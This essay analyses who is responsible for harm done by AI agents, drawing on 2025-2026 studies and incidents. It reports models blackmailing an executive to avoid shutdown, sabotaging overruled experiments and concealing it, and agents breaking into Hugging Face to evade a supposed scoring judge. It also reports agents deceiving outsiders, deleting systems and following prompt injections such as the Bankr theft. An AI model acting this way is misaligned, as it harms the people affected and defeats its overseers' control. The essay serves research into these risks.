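Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 is the best-known evidence for the bolder claim. According to VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives*, the study placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read company email and act without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was going to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In another scenario, set at a defence contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

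The researchers varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the model's existing goal and whether the company planned to replace the model. Either condition was enough to produce harmful behaviour. Models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have had the same goal, so the blackmail did not obviously serve that goal. The Decoder reports that models behaved mostly safely only when neither condition was present.

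Lynch and colleagues found a different pattern in 2026 models. In their main sabotage scenario, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed this in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. But nine of the models openly interfered, overriding their operators and telling them so, in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

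Another scenario produced both kinds of harm. A founder winding up his company asked his agent to help him mislead investors about a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs, and the human-actor model describes those runs well because the agent did what the founder wanted. In some other runs, the same model acted against him and sent warnings from his own laptop, in one case after he had told it to stop. The founder's aim was the same in every run, so an analyst who knew only that aim could not have predicted which outcome would occur.

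### Whether the scenarios were too contrived

Anthropic's researchers conceded much of this objection. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that they acknowledged forcing models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and wrote that real workplaces usually offer other options. They called another scenario, in which most models let an executive die, "extremely contrived".

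It helps to separate two quantities that determine how much harm agents do:

Harmful acts = M × d × h

M is the number of agent runs, d is the share of runs in which legitimate steps have failed and a harmful one would help, and h is how often the agent then takes the harmful step. In an invented example, a million runs with a d of 1 in 10,000 and an h of 5 per cent would produce five harmful acts, and a d of 1 in 1,000 would produce fifty. Laboratory tests estimate h only for situations that researchers chose because they were difficult, and they don't estimate d. A contrived scenario can therefore show that h is above zero, which is enough for step 3 of the argument, but only evidence from real deployments can show how common the harm is.

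Newer models also do much better on the original scenarios. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario a total of 48 times across four newer models and saw no harmful actions. The sample is small, though, and a model that blackmailed one time in five would still have about a one in four chance of showing no blackmail in its six runs of that scenario. Cooper and Velásquez suspect that developers' training now covers the published scenarios, and they call for harder and less public ones.

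A model may also recognise that it is being tested. VentureBeat reports that in the 2025 study, Claude blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested. This suggests that artificial tests understate the danger, though the runs may have differed in other ways too. A more direct experiment, which Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. But suspicion may not always improve behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs and acted covertly about as often in those as in the rest.

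Some researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic. For *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used language models to check each simulated workplace for signs that it was a test, and discarded runs in which the agent's private notes showed suspicion. In one of the remaining cases, a user dictated an email and told the agent to send it unchanged, but the agent sent a softened version. Altering an email is much milder than blackmail, though this task was much closer to an office agent's routine work.

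### Whether the instructions pushed them into it

Irregular's managing agent had orders to be ruthless, to make its subordinates work around any obstacle, and not to "take no for an answer." A critic can fairly say that a person wrote those orders and that a human employee might have cut corners too.

Irregular replies that such wording is standard practice because it makes agents better at their jobs. This defends the tests as realistic, but the wording may still have caused the behaviour. Irregular lists encouragement to show initiative as a contributing factor, alongside unrestricted tools, obstacles such as "access denied" messages, and agents urging each other on. Running the same jobs with and without the pushy sentences could settle the question, but Irregular reports no such comparison.

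The 2025 study provides a partial substitute, because the researchers added explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage. VentureBeat reports that the blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Instructions clearly matter a lot, but in more than a third of runs the model did something they expressly ruled out, and it is hard to say that whoever wrote them chose the blackmail. The study used contrived scenarios and no other safeguards, such as monitoring, so the 37 per cent figure is little evidence of how often blackmail would occur in a well-run office.

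### Whether this is an ordinary engineering fault

Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says the agents "behaved like a genie". A genie grants a wish as worded, which causes trouble when the wisher forgets to rule something out. On this view, the accountant's agent had a bad specification, which someone should fix as they would a fault in any other machine.

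The strongest evidence for this objection comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of chat conversations and included no examples of an agent using tools. When the researchers improved the training, the behaviour declined sharply. Anthropic's post on the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test.

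However, correcting an AI's misbehaviour seems unlike repairing a machine, because explaining the ethical reasons for good behaviour helped much more than examples alone. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Training on scenarios that resembled the test also hid the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than a later model without that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of zero doesn't guarantee good behaviour outside the situations they tested.

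"Fault" and "threat actor" may both be accurate descriptions. The developer can retrain the model, so it makes sense for the developer to look for a fault. A company can't retrain someone else's agent that is trying to enter its systems, so it has to treat the agent as something like an attacker. The choice between the two descriptions depends on what the description is for, so experiments can't settle it.

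### Whether "actor" suggests too much

Security analysts probably think of a "threat actor" as a person or gang with motives such as money or revenge, a fear of prison, and habits that persist from one attack to the next. An AI agent, which cannot be arrested and has no savings to lose, may have none of these.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They think the model was treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in science fiction might. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. A human blackmailer would not stop because someone called him by a different name. A desire to survive is therefore a doubtful explanation of the 2025 results, even though some models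 wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues treat such written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

The reply is to keep the term but drop most of its usual implications. The thin account of intent supports the predictions that an agent will look for another route when something blocks it and may use whatever access is within reach, but it supports none about fear, greed or loyalty. Even if the model was only continuing a story, the executive would still have received the threat. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute deceived real people during a test, and that the Institute called the deception a by-product of following instructions rather than intentional. On the thin account, a harmful step that an agent takes because it serves an assigned task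 still counts as intended, so the Institute and the people it disagrees with may differ only over the word "intentional".

Some analysts have begun to use the term in this restricted way. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) profile an AI agent as a "non-human threat actor", though they note that nobody has yet validated their frameworks against real incidents. Tests on models can't show whether the label misleads the analysts who use it.

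The word "actor" also suggests a single one. In Irregular's research job, the agent that broke in had already reported that it couldn't do the task, and the agent that pressed it to continue could only send messages. The break-in required both agents and a person who had told one of them never to accept a refusal.

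## The view that harm can arise without any single actor

A third view is that some harms have no main culprit, whereas people who blame a human and people who blame the agent both assume that each harm has one. Several people and programs each do something reasonable, or at worst slightly careless, and the combination causes the harm. This view applies Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective to much smaller systems than the railways of 1914.

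Harm could arise without any single actor in at least three ways. An AI agent may take orders from someone it shouldn't be working for, several agents may interact badly, or an organisation may gradually stop checking what its agent does.

### A program with two masters

Security researchers knew about the first problem long before AI agents existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, and they could name a file where it would put its debugging notes. The company also let the compiler write to the directory that held the billing records, because the compiler kept statistics about its own use there. One customer named the billing file as the place for his notes, and the compiler overwrote the records.

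The compiler was a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. It had some authority from the customer and some from the company, and could not keep the two separate.

Hardy asks who was to blame but doesn't name anyone. The code that saved the notes was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission, but someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice this. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm, and his explanation doesn't depend on it.

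This problem is worse for AI agents that read email or web pages. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may follow the instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone without direct access to an AI system writes text that the system later reads and treats as an instruction.

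Databases used to have a weakness similar to prompt injection, and engineers fixed it by making them keep instructions separate from data. David C doubts that anyone can do the same for language models, because a model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. He calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

The consequences depend on what the agent is allowed to do. A model that only scores CVs can get one unsuitable person an interview, but an agent that can open files and send messages can do much more damage. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that meant a malicious email could make it send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. The paper notes that the attacker in such cases is whoever supplied the text, and that the user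 is innocent.

### The theft through Bankr

In May 2026 a thief used two AI agents, Bankr and Grok, to steal cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr is an assistant that makes payments when people ask it to in posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the thief got Grok to publish a reply that Bankr treated as a payment order from the wallet's owner. Bankr then sent the thief three billion units of a currency called DRB.

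Some details are uncertain because the thief's message was no longer online and CryptoSlate had to rely on posts about the theft. However, Bankr's team confirmed that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the order.

Much of the human-actor model still applies here. The thief wanted the money and chose both the wallet and the method, so the assumptions about aim and choice hold. The assumption about attribution also holds fairly well. His X profile disappeared within minutes, but a group representing DRB holders says the community obtained his personal details. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the group also says he offered to return 80 per cent of the money only after that. If so, pressure on one person recovered most of the loss, which gives some support to the leverage assumption. But stopping him would have left the same vulnerability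 for others to exploit.

Uplift is the part of the human-actor model that fits this case worst. The agents mainly gave the thief the use of someone else's permission to spend, rather than making him better at stealing. This looks like an enormous uplift in the model's formula, since he presumably had no chance of emptying that wallet without the agents. But a developer who measured how much its AI model helps would-be thieves plan would probably have found nothing unusual.

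Another assumption of the human-actor model is that the person the agent works for has the harmful aim. Bankr was working for Grok's account, and anyone who traced the payment order would have found that it came from Grok. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so there was hardly a user who could have had that aim.

Chhabra and colleagues describe unintentional prompt injection, which has no attacker. A badly worded request or the gradual build-up of context in a long conversation can override an agent's standing instructions. The human-actor model could be extended to include people who use someone else's AI system to do harm, but it still would not cover these cases.

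Suppose a supplier emails a corrected invoice to the accountant from the earlier example and forgets to remove a note telling its own staff to "cancel all previous invoices for this client". The accountant's agent reads the note and cancels those invoices in her books, and her firm misses three payments. The note would have done no harm if a person had read it, and the accountant's instructions to the agent were clear. No one in this case intended harm, so there is no thief to add to the model.

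### Agents that are each harmless alone

The Bankr theft depended on the connection between two agents. Grok only wrote a reply, and Bankr only carried out what looked like an order. Someone at Bankr had foreseen this danger, because an earlier version of its agent ignored everything Grok posted. CryptoSlate reports that the developers left out that protection when they rewrote the agent.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among agents into three kinds according to the agents' incentives. The examples here are invented:

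- Miscoordination: the agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. Two agents at one firm both notice an unpaid bill, and both pay it.
- Conflict: the agents have different goals and harm each other or bystanders in pursuing them. Two firms' agents each book far more delivery slots than they need, to keep them from the other, and a pharmacy can't get one.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where other people rely on them to compete. Two shops' pricing agents both keep their prices high.

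Collusion can happen without a plot. Suppose two shops sell the same model of kettle, and each owner tells an AI agent to earn as much profit as possible on it. If both shops charge a high price, each earns $10,000 a week. If both charge a low price, each earns $6,000. If only one charges the low price, it earns $14,000 and the other earns $2,000.

In any single week, an agent does better by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. But suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the low price in every later week. Cutting the price then gains 4,000 dollars once and loses 4,000 dollars in each week that follows. If w is the weight an agent gives to next week's profit relative to this week's, then in thousands of dollars it does at least as well by keeping the price high when

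10 / (1 − w) ≥ 14 + 6w / (1 − w)

This simplifies to w ≥ ½, so an agent that weights next week at least half as heavily as this week has reason to leave the price alone. The customers overpay, although neither owner asked for that and the agents never exchanged a message. The calculation shows that agents could end up colluding this way, but it can't show how often they do.

Failures like these are hard to find by testing because each agent behaves properly by itself. A firm with 50 agents can test each one alone in 50 tests, but testing every pair would take 1,225 (50 × 49 / 2), and some failures occur only with three or more agents.

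Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents trust each other too readily. Chhabra and colleagues cite Lupinacci and colleagues, who found 94.4 per cent of the agents they tested vulnerable to prompt injection, 83.3 per cent to a backdoor planted in material the agent looks up, and 100 per cent to attacks that exploit trust between agents. So the few agents that withstood an ordinary injection still failed when the attack came through another agent. The percentages would fit a sample of only 18, though. The researchers also carried out the attacks themselves, so the experiment shows how far one bad instruction could spread, but it doesn't show harm arising without anyone intending it.

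The break-ins in Irregular's research job and at Hugging Face come closer, since both involved several agents working together and no person had asked for either. But one of Irregular's agents had been told to be ruthless, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so neither case clearly shows harm arising among agents with ordinary instructions.

### Trust that grows until nobody checks

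Problems can also arise when an organisation uses only one agent. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners from security, AI safety and related fields, concluded that human oversight weakens as an agent proves useful. People read its output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and eventually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. To detect this kind of failure, an analyst would have to watch the people as well as the agent.

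Each step can be a sensible response to experience. Suppose a coding agent proposes n changes a month, a share f of them are harmful, a reviewer reads a share r, and he catches a share c of the harmful ones he reads. The number that get through is:

Harmful changes that get through = n × f × (1 − r × c)

If an AI agent makes 1,000 changes a month, 2 of them harmful, and a reviewer reads them all and catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones, 0.2 harmful changes get through each month, or about one every five months. A year later the agent has improved, and only 1 in 1,000 changes is harmful. The reviewer has noticed how rarely he finds anything, so he now reads one change in four. The number of harmful changes that get through is now 1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.775 a month, nearly four times as many as before, although the agent makes half as many harmful changes. Nobody decided to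 accept this increase, and the reviewer may have spent the time he saved on something useful.

The best-known case that may fit this pattern is a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. It affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. There are two accounts of the outage.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the critical account that four people gave the Financial Times. They said engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and the agent decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and given them the same permissions. Kiro's changes did not need a second approval, although such changes normally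 did. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It considers the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customer asked about it. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and said that Kiro asks before acting by default. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other outage happened elsewhere in Amazon.

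Outside accounts don't settle the matter. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes the agent's autonomous actions as central to the outages and its changes as unauthorised. But an AI system wrote that summary, and even the newspaper's sources said engineers had allowed the agent to make changes. Bollinger and colleagues treat the critical account as fact and describe the agent as "working as designed".

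In both accounts, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage. The accounts disagree about whether the agent's choice mattered. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but an engineer asked to make a small repair would probably have hesitated before deleting something that customers were using. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but the mistakes could still be of a different kind.

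The evidence that trust had drifted before the outage is only circumstantial. A few weeks earlier, Amazon had encouraged its engineers to use Kiro over other companies' tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). An unnamed Amazon engineer later told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether" (*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, 2026). Showing that the team responsible for the outage had become laxer in its reviews would require a record of those reviews over time, which neither source provides.

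Nolan describes a clearer example on a smaller scale. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a set-up mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as safe to delete. It erased a database with years of course data, which he later recovered with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and, by letting it both make and execute the changes, had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. He blamed himself, which is reasonable for someone working alone, but in a large company different people may have removed each of those checks.

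Amazon's retail business supplied an example of harm without a single actor in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, one lasting six hours. An internal document reportedly listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents until someone deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have.

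Even in Amazon's account, the incident required an outdated page, a tool that relied on it, an engineer who trusted the tool, and a system that didn't contain the mistake. Calling it "user error" accounts only for the engineer's part. The page was presumably correct when someone wrote it, like the code in Hardy's compiler.

### Whether the investigation just stopped too early

An obvious objection is that "no single actor" means nobody looked hard enough. Someone left the protection out of Bankr's new version, someone at AWS set up permissions that were too broad, and someone should have updated the wiki. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* makes this argument about the March outages, blaming reliance on "a powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards". The earlier worry about blame also applies, because if everyone contributed a little, each can blame the others.

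Defenders of this view reply that a longer investigation usually finds more people involved, not a single culprit. Suppose an agent does serious harm only when its permissions are too broad, a reviewer misses the problem and an automatic stop fails. If each failure occurs independently in 1 run in 20, all three coincide in 1 run in 8,000, or 12.5 times a year on average across 100,000 annual runs. After each harmful event, an investigator will find three failures and can truthfully say that fixing any one would have prevented the harm. The investigator can easily find someone to blame, but that person will have been no more careless than those responsible for the other two failures.

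The arithmetic also shows why drift is dangerous. If everyone comes to trust the agent a little more and each failure becomes twice as common, harmful events rise eightfold, to 100. An investigator looking only for an unusually careless person would miss the change, because everyone's standards had slipped together.

Amazon's response to the December outage suggests that the company partly agrees with this view. It blamed a user's error, but its remedies included a second reviewer for everyone with access to live systems. Il Foglio blames humans in its headline, but likewise concludes that such incidents arise from the interaction between the agent and the person speaking to it, which no regulation assigns to anyone.

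But the objection is right that in all the real cases here, at least one person or company could probably have prevented the harm by acting differently. Often there were several points at which someone could have intervened. These cases therefore don't meet the strict definition of a structural risk, under which correcting any one party would not have prevented the harm.

Harm might arise without any single actor if a thousand investors each told an agent to sell a certain share when its price fell by 5 per cent. If the price fell that far, the agents would all sell and it would collapse. An investigator might find no investor whose different decision would have prevented the crash. But if all the agents ran on the same model, its developer might have been able to change them all at once, which would give the investigator a single party to question.

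## Who chose the harmful act in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

One view is that a person always makes the harmful choice, another is that an AI agent sometimes does, and the third is that nobody in particular does. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 are a better test of these views than argument alone, because several left detailed records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

For each incident, one can ask who set the goal, who picked the target, who picked the means, who knew about the harmful act before or while it happened, and whether screening the user would have prevented it. Screening means checking who wants to use an AI system and for what purpose, and turning away people with harmful aims. This defence follows directly from the human-actor model, so any incident that screening could not have prevented casts doubt on the model.

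### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against more than 30 organisations, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold*. Claude Code mapped the targets' systems without human guidance and used custom code to exploit weaknesses in them. People chose the targets, and AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

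That figure measures the AI's share of the labour, not its share of the responsibility. People decided to spy and chose the targets, so they would have been the attackers even if AI had done 99 per cent of the work. The figure matters more for uplift, because a team that does only 10 to 20 per cent of the work in each operation can run five to ten times as many operations as it could by hand. Screening also had a chance of working in this case, because the attackers depended on a company that could close their accounts.

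People also directed a 2026 intrusion into a large company's network that took less than ten hours. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) reports the investigation by Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The AI agents chose many of the means, because they revised their plans as they went. But the attacker gave the orders, and even had an agent write an 80-page report on the weaknesses the intrusion had exploited. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* quotes an outside analyst who called it a "human-directed intrusion" with delegated tactical work.

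In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a start-up that does cyber work for the US military and government, spent a few days trying to break into Anthropic and failed. Cathedral then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through another company's business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Few incidents come this close to a measurement of uplift, because the same team attacked the same target with and without agents. But this is only one case, and the agents may have benefited from what the researchers had already learned.

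Cathedral reported its break-in through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Anthropic accused the firm of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Screening would probably have let Cathedral through, since it looked like a customer with a legitimate reason to test security.

Some attacks hit too many organisations for anyone to pick each victim by name. The attackers choose which software to target, and any organisation that runs it can become a victim. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing office printing, that compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

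Reports of directed attacks have continued since then. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source agent framework. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. In all these cases, a person or group wanted to break in, so the human-actor model's assumption about aim holds. People also chose the targets, or at least the kind of target, so the model's assumption about choice holds for targets, but it holds much less for the means of attack.

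### An agent that changed its target

The directed attack mentioned earlier, in which an agent looked for a better target without being asked, fits the human-actor model less well. A Chinese-speaking attacker known as "knaithe" sent an agent an instruction over Telegram and apparently left it to work alone. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that researchers know the details because the agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation.

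The agent, which ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, first looked for servers running a program called Langflow. It found 84, judged that one might be vulnerable, and failed to get in. It then surveyed ten families of software products and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, after weighing the severity of the products' known flaws against how widely organisations used them. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) says the agent sampled about 100 n8n systems in China, probed roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions, but didn't break into any of them.

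The switch exposed a different set of organisations to attack, and the agent seems to have made it without asking. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* says that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". The Hacker News reports more cautiously that researchers recovered no further input from him in that session. The breadth of his instruction also matters. If he told the agent to break into whatever it could, the switch was part of carrying out his order, but if he named Langflow, the agent went beyond it.

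He chose the harmful aim in either case, and he also caused all the confirmed damage. The operation attacked more than 460 systems, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, all from attacks he carried out by hand. Unit 42 also reported that he ran commands on 11 other systems, and The Hacker News could not reconcile the two counts. The human-actor model therefore accounts for the confirmed harm, since the agent's choices led only to failed attempts. But those attempts failed because of how the targets were set up, and similar ones might succeed against other organisations.

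To stop the attacker, screening would have had to work at many companies at once. He had access to at least five Chinese models and had briefly tested Western tools, so a single provider that turned him away would probably not have prevented an attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No attacker directed OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

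OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Agents were told to use only that flaw and that any other approach would count as a failure. But the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs cannot be broken into that way. People therefore set the goal, but they unintentionally gave many agents one that could not be achieved within the rules.

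Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent thought a private dataset on Hugging Face might contain useful information and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent found working credentials exposed on the internet. On 11 July, after an agent showed that it could extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack.

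No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and it's hard to say that any one agent did. The agent that first raised the idea was interested in a single dataset, and the one that found the credentials was following up a request. The investigators had AI systems classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven were seeking information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour, so most seem to have joined without orders.

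This is one of the best real examples of how harm can arise without a single actor, because so many agents contributed to the choice. The example is imperfect because many of the agents knowingly used stolen credentials, which is worse than slight carelessness.

The agents also falsely believed that an automated judge would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get around this judge. OpenAI had set up no such check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had answers that would have earned a perfect score. Someone who knew exactly what OpenAI wanted and how it scored the test would have had no reason to expect the attack.

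However, OpenAI had received a warning before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to an internal system that supplied agents with software packages. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused that system to fail, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the flaw that had given agents access, wiped the system, and approved a restart on 7 July.

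OpenAI's staff knew before the restart that the agents could get into systems they weren't supposed to control. This is the strongest evidence for widening the definition of misuse to include reckless deployment. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though they did not test this. None of this shows that a person chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted anyone to attack it.

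Screening the users would not have helped, because they were OpenAI's own researchers with a legitimate purpose. But the filters might have helped, because they respond to what an agent does, regardless of who started it.

### How much the investigators could check

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident.

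OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined the attack. If so, a human decision about training helped cause the attack, though it was not a decision to attack anyone.

Another weakness is that the investigators could not read all the records themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that made up the other 5 per cent of the agents. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading. They could not rule out that it deliberately misled them.

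The evidence that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without a human order is fairly strong, because the agents left a large volume of messages and Hugging Face published its own timeline. The percentages for motives are less reliable. AI systems classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to inspect those classifications in detail, so the difference between 97 and 89 agents with a given motive probably means little.

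### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month, while comparing two practice networks by having seven AI models attack them in 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

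In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to try to get it approved, but the project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

Nobody at AISI picked the project or suggested deceiving anyone. But the staff had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could do. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. AISI accepts that these decisions partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider internet access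 as models improved.

In September, AISI reported on a test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with the filters off. The whole environment was simulated, so no outsider was at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, and the agent in July had tried something similar.

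The simulation makes it less likely that the July incident was a one-off, but like the laboratory experiments discussed earlier, it can't show how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests, Australia and India

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The company announced another case in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

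A misconfigured test makes it harder to say who picked the target. Suppose an agent is told to attack a fictional company, and a set-up error leads it to a real one. The agent might think it was still doing the exercise, in which case neither a person nor the agent chose to harm an outsider. Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake, and it would fit the view that harm can arise without a single actor. But an agent might also see that it had left the exercise and carry on, as many did at Hugging Face, and the test could still be called misconfigured.

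Screening users would not have prevented the three breaches, because they began in evaluations. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has since introduced automated monitoring for misuse in a system for business customers. This may well help against criminals, but it doesn't address breaches that begin in evaluations.

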